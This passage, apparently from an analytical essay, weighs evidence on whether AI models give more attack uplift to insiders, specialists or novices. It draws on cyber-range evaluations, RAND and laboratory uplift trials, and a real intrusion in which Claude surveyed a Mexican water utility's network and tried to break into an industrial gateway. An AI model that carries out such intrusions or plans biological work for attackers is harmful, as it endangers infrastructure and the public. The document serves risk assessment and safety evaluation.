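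A harmless example from her interview, which Collins has also studied, partly supports each side. Western physicists didn't believe Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, because nobody else could match them. After the Cold War, a visiting Russian showed British colleagues the trick. The thread holding the sapphire needed grease, and the Russians used oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. By Collins's standard the trick was relational knowledge, and a model could repeat it if somebody had published it. But the British team took about a year to get the same results, so knowing the trick didn't replace practice.

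The other barriers aren't entirely separate from information either. In reply to the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck, *The WMDP Benchmark*, a 2024 test of hazardous knowledge in models, argues that automation and outsourcing may weaken that bottleneck and that some knowledge helps people get round it. Organisation may matter less if one person can direct a group of AI agents, which don't have to be persuaded to keep a secret. Sandbrink expected autonomous science systems to help small covert groups for this reason, though in biology a person or robot would still have to do the physical work.

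Intent is perhaps the hardest barrier to assess. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, doubted that terrorists would spend years on a covert biological programme when conventional explosives offered quick and certain results. But he also cites al-Qaeda's then deputy leader, who said the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If people's intentions depend partly on what they think is feasible, a model could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed.

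### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions that evidence could help settle.

| Question | Insiders and specialists gain most | Novices gain most | Neither gains much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models fail on obscure systems? | Yes, and the user has to know enough to fill the gap | Sometimes, but attackers can pick documented ones | Yes, and novices also miss errors about familiar ones |
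| Can models discover local details? | Seldom, without an insider or stolen documents | Increasingly, once an agent is inside a network | Perhaps in software, but not at a laboratory bench |
| Whom do trials show gaining? | People who already have some of the skill | People with little or none | Nobody by much, if the trial covers the whole task |
| Who actually attacks? | Insiders and specialists, with more success than before | Newcomers, in ways that were once beyond them | Mostly the same people as before, with similar results |

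Trial results may change as models improve. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it aimed most of its safeguards at novices. An expert gains little from a model that can supply only the basics, but more from one that can work on the expert's own problems. Trials of older models could therefore make novices look like the main beneficiaries even if specialists gain more from current ones. *Bio hazards* reports that there is still no good data on whether AI helps experienced biologists more than novices, and that several researchers worry particularly about people with some expertise.

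Records of real attacks are also hard to interpret. Novices could make up most of the attackers simply because there are so many of them, even if each gains almost nothing from a model. To show that novices gained most, investigators would need to know how often novices attempted attacks before they had models, how often they succeeded, and how much harm they did.

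## How far missing documentation holds a model back

Private local knowledge protects a target only if models do badly on poorly documented subjects and agents can't collect the missing facts themselves. Old but decent evidence shows that thin documentation limits what a model can recall. The evidence on what agents can find out is mostly from 2026, and much of it counts against the view that insiders gain most.

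### Remembering rare facts and looking them up

During training, a language model predicts the next word of a document, and the training program adjusts it slightly each time to make the right word more likely. A fact that appears in thousands of documents therefore contributes to thousands of small adjustments, while one that appears in a single old forum thread has very little effect. If a fact appears in none of the documents, the model can only guess from similar cases, and its guess will usually read as smoothly as a correct answer.

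*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured this effect by counting how many training documents mentioned the same people, places or things as a quiz question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. This held across many question sets, several bodies of training text and a range of model sizes. The researchers also found that the relationship was causal, not just a result of rare facts making for harder questions. Larger models remembered more rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about such facts competitively from memory.

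That estimate is a poor guide to current models, because developers have changed much more than model size since 2022. The researchers also found that giving the model relevant documents when it answered was a cheaper remedy, because its accuracy then depended less on what it had seen in training. Agents now routinely retrieve documents this way when they search the web or open files.

Search helps outsiders with rare published material, but it leaves the insider's advantage on unpublished material intact. Suppose the company that made the old factory boiler closed decades ago, and one enthusiast has put a scan of the boiler's manual online. A model working from memory would probably confuse the boiler with a better-known one, but an agent that can search may find the scan and read it. If the only copy of the manual is in a cabinet in the boiler house, searching won't help. The operator can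 still photograph the pages and upload them, but an outsider would have to get into the building first.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a harmless example of a model's memory failing. Researchers showed models social media photographs and asked where they were taken, without allowing search or any other tool. One photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Claude Mythos 5 located it correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet eventually answered Wellington, and Opus, after a good deal of confusion, answered Melbourne.

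This is only one photograph, but the error resembles the invented file names in the ZionSiphon malware. In both cases, a model that didn't know the particular facts apparently produced something plausible instead. Mythos 5's success also suggests that the best models now remember more obscure facts.

### Do models know less about factories than offices?

Thin documentation would be most likely to hold models back with operational technology. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' view that attacking industrial systems used to take expertise and effort that often deterred hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. Some of these experts work for companies that sell protection, which gives them a reason to say this, but several tests provide a check on their claim.

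The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. One imitates a company's office network and requires 32 steps to take over. The other imitates an industrial control system and requires seven. With a fixed computing budget, the average on the office range rose from 1.7 steps for the oldest model to 9.8 (31%) for the newest. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps (at most 20%), and no run completed more than three.

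The percentages of steps completed on the office and factory ranges can't be compared directly, because the steps vary a lot in difficulty. The best run on the office range completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. A higher percentage on the office range therefore doesn't by itself show that models understand offices but not factories.

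A later result casts more doubt on that conclusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this model solved the office range in 3 of 10 attempts but never solved the industrial one, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems included in that range. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

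In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10. This means a permanent shortage of industrial text wasn't what stopped the earlier version. But the model started with access to these networks, which had no active defenders, so the results don't show whether it could break in or succeed against active defenders.

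The ranges paper also found that raising the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. A novice with money can therefore buy some of the persistence an expert would otherwise supply, but not the expert's judgement about whether the work is going in the right direction.

That judgement made a difference in a test by the security company Forescout, published in September 2026. Its researchers already had a working attack on one industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery, and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar device. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a weaker version, Sonnet 4.6, failed, while a stronger one, Opus 4.6, succeeded after about eight hours, during which the researchers helped it past dead ends. Opus then permanently disabled the controller while trying to improve the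 attack. Forescout's Daniel dos Santos said the model had needed a researcher's help to focus on "what to exploit and how".

The people helping Claude were highly specialised, having already done the same job on a sister device, so eight hours is the time a specialist and a model took together. A novice might have spent all eight hours on a dead end without recognising it. Forescout's result is consistent with specialists gaining more than novices, but it doesn't establish this, because the account gives no results for a novice with the model or a specialist without it. The result also doesn't show what the strongest models can do. On AISI's office range, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in the April tests, against 22 for Mythos Preview.

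The disabled controller also suggests that attackers can't always recover from a mistake. An error on a physical device may destroy what the attacker was trying to use and alert the people who run it. Novices would probably make more of these errors, and an agent's ability to keep trying helps less when each failure can end the attempt.

Another security company, Frenos, tested models on planning an attack rather than carrying one out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan how to reach particular objectives. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts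 and the best foreign one in 36.2%.

A person using one of the top three models would apparently have needed to add little beyond the information about the target. This would benefit an insider who has that information or a thief who has stolen it. To measure how much the information helped, Frenos would have to run the same test without it and compare the scores. A plan that succeeds in the test may also fail on real equipment, where a wrong assumption about one machine can ruin every later step.

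### The intruder at the Monterrey water utility

In one real intrusion, an agent collected information about a site whose equipment its user apparently didn't understand. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to help with one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

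Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack scripts that AI models had written. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between the plant's control systems and its office computers. The intruder hadn't set out to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude worked out what the gateway was for without being told, identified it as an important target and researched the manufacturer's documentation. It then tried to get in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems.

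In this case, general knowledge of industrial gateways came from the model's training and from published manuals, but exploring the network was what revealed that this utility had one and where it was. Dragos says that the model recognised the industrial connection within hours of getting into the office network, and that people doing the same work by hand usually take considerably longer. An intruder who might otherwise have missed the gateway got advice fairly close to a specialist's.

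But the login still stopped the intruder. An employee with access to the gateway would have known the password, which is about the simplest kind of private local knowledge and can't be worked out from engineering theory. At Monterrey, then, the model seems to have closed much of the gap between a novice and a specialist, but to have got stuck where an insider could have continued. We can't tell whether the intruder would have tried to do anything harmful with the controls after logging in, or would have succeeded.

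### Unusual arrangements of ordinary parts

Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that the Monterrey intruder relied on well-documented methods. This seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that AI makes "unique and obscure configurations" exploitable. Anthropic made this claim in its account of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it.

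I think that these claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things.

Dragos says the model invented nothing, and Anthropic says models quickly understand unfamiliar systems. The Monterrey case is an example of both. An attacker doesn't need to invent anything if the victim's unusual network is made up of ordinary products with public manuals.

Most of Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases seem to be of this kind. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Companies set up their cloud systems differently, but most rent them from a few large suppliers that publish extensive documentation. An agent can therefore read the settings, look up what they mean and work out how the systems are arranged. The ShinyHunters cases provide little evidence about components with no public documentation,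 which are harder to work out.

Anthropic also has no count of how often agents failed because a system was obscure, and a report on notable misuse would be unlikely to include such failures. One of its few examples involving physical equipment is weak because it relies on a claim by attackers who were trying to extort money. They told an energy company that they could remotely control the charging current of customers' electric-car chargers.

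The models used at Monterrey are also old by now. In October 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a harder test of what agents can learn for themselves. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, built a mock factory network in its lab with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robot arm. It told the models where the network's boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents. The models still met all eight of the firm's objectives, and in the last one a model moved the arm. They needed human approval before any physical action.

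Some of what the models learned was local knowledge. One model changed the wrong version of an operator's screen, saw no effect and looked for the version in use. Another recognised from a device's network traffic that the device was critical to safety. New employees learn much about a workplace the same way, by watching what happens and trying things. The models mostly used methods that a skilled engineer could have used, but they sped up work that used to take several specialists days.

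A laboratory factory is easier to learn than a real one in at least one respect, because it presumably hasn't had decades of undocumented repairs. Booz Allen also chose the objectives itself, and most involved taking control of equipment. Moving a robot arm doesn't require knowing which movement would ruin a week's production. The test is therefore strong evidence that agents can find and operate unfamiliar equipment, but weaker evidence that they understand what it does in the factory.

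### A harder network, and a fault that its owners had missed

AISI's newest range removed another objection to the earlier tests, that the designers had left a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a better-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12.

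The models received only an objective. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a skilled human attacker would charge for two days' work.

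AISI cautions that its simulated network was small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate. Such systems could help an attacker because they are often badly protected, but they could also mislead an agent that treats every record as correct. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their safeguards. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

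Open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the leading closed models by around seven months on the older office range, according to *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, The Decoder's account of AISI's August results. AISI couldn't tell whether models that failed there lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. This makes it hard to use such tests to measure the effect of missing documentation, because a model can fail on an obscure system for reasons unrelated to the system's obscurity.

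Agents can also discover facts that insiders don't know. In a defensive exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses. The models found a configuration fault that an attacker could exploit only by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An employee of many years knows how people use the systems but may not know every way the settings interact, and a newcomer with an agent may learn more about those interactions than the employee knows.

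Access to a live system can be more useful than documents about it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security company XBOW found access to a running system often mattered more to Claude Mythos Preview than access to the system's source code. Many weaknesses come from configuration or from how individually secure parts work together. Even when the fault was entirely in the code, removing the live system reduced the model's performance more than removing the code. If the same is true of industrial sites, a connection to the equipment is more useful to an attacker than stolen plans, and an employee's access may be more useful than the employee's files.

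### Facts that nobody had bothered to collect

Some local facts are scattered across public sources, and finding them used to take more work than they were worth. Anthropic argues that much of the protection people and facilities have from intelligence gathering comes from cost rather than secrecy. The data is often free or cheap, but analysts who can search it and connect the pieces are expensive.

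Anthropic's location tests show how much less effort it now takes to work out where a photograph was taken. On 6,000 photographs, the median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 47 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5 and 384 km for Sonnet 5. Anthropic compared these results with published ones from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 1,714 km for players in a much lower division.

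The comparison is only approximate because the players and the models did not see the same images. The players could look and move around in street scenes, whereas the models saw single photographs of much more varied places. Still, the best models beat the best players by a wide margin with less to look at, so it is reasonable to call them expert at this task.

Anthropic also asked models to find the home areas of 1,697 anonymised people from a week of their tweets, this time with a search tool. Median errors for the Claude models ranged from 20 to 31 km, compared with 727 km for guessing New York every time. The test didn't include a human comparison. The tweets came from a public collection from 2010, but the models couldn't place people from their pseudonyms alone, which suggests they hadn't memorised the answers.

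A median error of 20 km is small enough to identify a city but not a house. At least one model reliably got within 1 km for only 8% of the people in the test, and most of those people had revealed their location by naming a place, such as a street or a university hall. The models were mainly good at noticing what people had already published. In a related test on invented social media accounts, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical sample that a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

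These tests concern people, so applying them to industrial sites takes some guesswork, but facts about a site can be scattered in the same way. The make of the boiler's replacement feed pump might appear in the supplier's newsletter, or in the background of a photograph from an open day. Hayek argued that nobody gathers such facts in one place. This was partly because gathering them cost too much. When an agent can do it for a few dollars, knowledge that seemed private may turn out to have been public but inconvenient to find.

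Cheaper analysis helps established organisations as well as novices. Anthropic expects it to let individuals and small groups do work that was previously beyond them, and to let well-resourced organisations use data they already hold but never had time to examine. An intelligence agency with years of unread material would benefit from both the cheaper labour and the private data, as the complements argument predicts.

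### What an agent can't read

The boiler shows where an agent's view from inside a network ends:

| Fact about the boiler | Where it exists | Could an agent on the factory's network learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which controller runs the burner | On the network | Yes |
| The temperature that sets off the alarm | In the controller's settings | Yes |
| The make of the replacement feed pump | On an old invoice | If somebody scanned it |
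| Where the rerouted pipe goes | On the boiler-house wall | No, and the old drawings would mislead it |
| That the left-hand gauge reads low | In the operators' heads | Only if the gauge sends readings that it can compare with others |
| Why the night shift leaves a valve slightly open | In the operators' heads | Only if somebody explained it in a log or a message |
| How the burner sounds when something is off | In the operator's trained ear | Probably not |

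The pipe is the most awkward case for an agent. The agent would find drawings that look like what it needs, but they would be wrong, and it would find nothing on the network to show that. An operator wouldn't trust the drawings, and neither would a visiting engineer who looked at the wall.

*From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, a blog post from the industrial security company Insane Cyber, describes a model as having "no eyes, no ears, and no hands" inside a plant, and argues that models need help to understand what is normal there and how serious a mistake would be. Cameras and sensors can provide some of the missing information, but only where somebody has installed and connected them. The plant's physical setup can also block an agent that has understood everything correctly. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

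How much these gaps protect a site depends on what the attacker wants. Someone stealing customer records doesn't need to know about the valve. Someone who only wants to stop the boiler may not need to either, since switching equipment off rarely takes a deep understanding of it. The unrecorded facts matter most to an attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of physical damage or keep the operators from noticing until it is too late. Insiders still have an advantage in that kind of attack, and none of these tests shows an agent overcoming it.

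A former operator's advantage is less secure, because they remember the boiler as it was on their last day, while an agent on the network can read its current settings. But the former operator may know why those settings were chosen, and could tell the agent which drawings to ignore.

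## What controlled trials show about novices and skilled users

Researchers have run controlled trials of uplift in hacking and biology. Novices gained a lot on written biology tests, and they may have gained more than trained people on an easy hacking task. In the largest public laboratory trial, model access did not significantly help them finish the work. Most of these trials used models from 2025, and few included real experts. None of the trials varied whether participants had inside information about the target, so they provide only indirect evidence about insiders.

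### Breaking into practice systems

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried to break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial was limited to people below expert level, so neither group represents specialists.

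On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains (18 and 5 points) could easily be due to chance. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of the participants were novices and that about half of each group finished the task. The 95% margin of error would then be about 22 points in either direction for the novices' gain, and about 31 points for the difference between the two groups' gains.

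The details fit the idea that novices gained more. AI helped them most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than simply adding a boost at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, against 1.4 times for technical participants, though this wasn't significant either and leaves out everyone who failed. Refusals probably reduced the measured benefit a little. Models refused a request from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

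RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. In the earlier trial, people had worked on the harder challenges with a chatbot for up to eight hours and almost always failed.

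The first trial therefore shows what people could do with 2025 chatbots, but is a poor guide to what a novice can do now. The retest also suggests that the participants were part of the bottleneck, because a chatbot user has to understand the advice, type the commands, and describe what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. The retest can't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent and how much from better models, because RAND changed both at once.

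If an agent solves a challenge every time, the trial's implications about who gains most also change, because everyone who uses the agent gains the difference between their unaided success rate and 100%. Suppose 20% of novices and 50% of technical participants could finish the easiest challenge unaided. With the agent, novices would gain 80 percentage points and technical participants 50. On the harder challenges, which almost everyone in both groups had failed, both would gain nearly 100 points. Skill would then hardly affect success, at least on these tasks.

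Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, but it is still an inference, because the retest included no novices. The people running the agents had designed the study and could presumably recognise a hung process. A trial with beginners would be better evidence. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that the practice systems had no active defenders, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

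The challenges were also self-contained, so an outsider had all the information an employee would have had. One agent did discover a minor local fact about its target, but only because nobody had cleaned up the system after a different model worked on it. The agent noticed the progress that model had left behind and used it, which saved time and money.

### What a hacking competition adds

Competition data covers many more people, but with weaker controls. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using human-supervised AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. About 73% of the AI teams that tried a challenge solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

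Teams chose their own group, so the difference may partly reflect who likes working with agents. Hack The Box also sells training in cybersecurity and in using AI for it, and the document recommends that companies invest in both.

The AI teams' lead looked very different depending on how Hack The Box measured it:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
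|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

The solve rates can be used to argue that novices gain most, and the speeds that experts do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) takes the second view, even though the solve-rate advantage was largest when the comparison included the weaker teams. The speeds for all teams are also in doubt, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average, though it agrees that the top AI teams were several times faster.

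The falling ratio doesn't show that better teams gained less, because good human teams already solve many challenges, which limits how large the ratio can be. Hack The Box doesn't give solve rates for each rank, but its figures by difficulty show that a ratio and a gain in percentage points can move in opposite directions. AI teams solved 42.6% of "very easy" challenges, and human teams solved 19.1%. On "easy" challenges the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the ratio was higher but the gap in percentage points was smaller.

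Rank is also a bad measure of skill here because an excellent agent could lift a mediocre team near the top, where it would count as elite. If the top 5% was taken separately from each group, it includes only six AI teams. To find out whether skilled people gain more from agents, Hack The Box would have needed to measure each team's skill first and then assign the agents at random.

In 2025, the best human team still beat the best AI team, solving all 36 challenges to the AI team's 32. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a different series of contests, the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026. The challenges changed between years, so the increase can't confidently be attributed to AI.

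### Biology on a screen

In biology, testing people's knowledge costs much less than testing their practical work, and the two kinds of test have produced different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices' knowledge with eight sets of biology problems, which they worked on at a computer. The researchers were mainly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Some participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest had only the internet, without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

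The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, so most answers were still wrong.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four written tests that had expert scores. On a virology test, they scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They worked without models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same models would have helped them.

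Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did the longer tasks that needed programming. Ten people is a small sample for a claim about novices in general, even if each answered many questions.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% unaided, almost twice the score of novices with models. Many participants apparently lost marks by overruling good answers or failing to ask for them. Much of the novices' uplift therefore came from the model's own ability. In RAND's two studies, the agents also did better without the participants.

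Models gave no significant benefit on one task, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave everyone the key published paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had little to add once people had the paper. They also note flaws in the task: the instructions for human participants accidentally left out a required section, and models sometimes refused to help.

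If their explanation is right, the paper substituted for the model because both supplied published expertise. An insider's unpublished facts wouldn't substitute for it in the same way.

In the UK government's tests, non-experts with AI were also almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a feasible plan is a harder test than answering multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show whether the same people could carry the plan out.

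### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers, from the Massachusetts research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to four hours a day, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain a poor result.

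The main measure was how many people completed three tasks using a harmless stand-in: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Success rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the tasks afterwards in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models as without them. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, so the result is consistent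 with no effect.

There were some signs that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with models also generally got further through the tasks. As in RAND's trial, the models seem to have been better at helping novices start than at helping them finish.

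Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text has to describe. Over the weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. In molecular cloning, models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no better at requesting the right ones.

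Hong and colleagues also checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from models, and found no sign that they did. They could run the check only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They had also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on work in the relevant techniques, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Because the check compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, it is only weak evidence about specialists.

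One of the people who ran the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. But four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The writer argues for running large trials about twice a year and starting now to develop ways to test experts. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the work is new research rather than an established procedure.

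In a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (December 2025) gave a routine task using bacteria to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had finished, but the paper gives conflicting totals of two and three for the internet-only group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

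During preparations for the trial, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Its instructions were presumably based on what laboratory equipment is usually like, not on the machines in front of the volunteers. Anyone could see that the button wasn't there, but a novice wouldn't necessarily know what to press instead. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem.

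### People who already know biology

Anthropic has tested more experienced people, though in small numbers and only on written plans. For its April 2026 safety document on Claude Mythos Preview, it asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten who used an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and nobody in any group produced a complete plan.

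Trained biologists gain from a model, at least in planning. But Mythos Preview, working as an agent without a biologist, averaged 4.0 errors over five runs. If a PhD adds nothing measurable to the plan, a novice who let the agent work alone might produce one about as good. Like RAND's retest, the newest evidence therefore suggests that skill matters less for written plans.

Other experts who probed the same model for weaknesses disagreed with this. Several independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One warned that this could be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Experts in virology and weapons defence could consistently use the model to work out largely feasible scenarios, but the PhD biologists in a separate exercise couldn't. Anthropic took this difference as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already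 have.

That conclusion conflates how dangerous the experts' plans were with how much the model improved them. The experts produced the best and most dangerous plans, but Anthropic also acknowledges that experts can find credible routes without a model, so their gain from using it may have been modest. Someone deciding whom to worry about needs to know both, and this exercise mostly measured the quality of the final plans.

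In September 2026 Anthropic published a closer comparison of specialists and generalists using Mythos 5.1. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed details the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Across its tests, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors,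 while others carried them forward.

With only five teams, the exercise is a set of case studies. No group worked without the model, so the results can't show who gained more from it. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have done the task without the model, which suggests large gains for nearly everyone. The exercise is decent evidence that a model can help a biologist do a neighbouring specialist's job, but because both groups had doctorates, it doesn't tell us much about people with no background in biology.

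### Employees and their own firm's knowledge

Workplace studies come closer to testing what private local knowledge is worth.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff whose AI tool was trained on the firm's own records, and found that it helped beginners most. The tool was probably passing on what experienced colleagues had already worked out, which would have helped those colleagues less. This suggests that a newcomer can benefit from private knowledge once a model has it. For misuse, the nearest equivalent is an outsider who steals a company's records and gives them to a model.

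METR's 2025 trial tested software developers working on code they knew well. They took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The original result is a warning that knowing a system thoroughly doesn't guarantee a gain from a model, especially when explaining the system to the model takes longer than doing the work. It is weak evidence about today's agents, which can read the code for themselves.

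AI can also mislead skilled people in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which the GPT-4 of 2023 made 758 management consultants faster and better at most tasks. The researchers also included one business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts. The argument that specialists gain most assumes that they notice a model's mistakes, which these consultants often failed to do.

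### A trial that would separate the views

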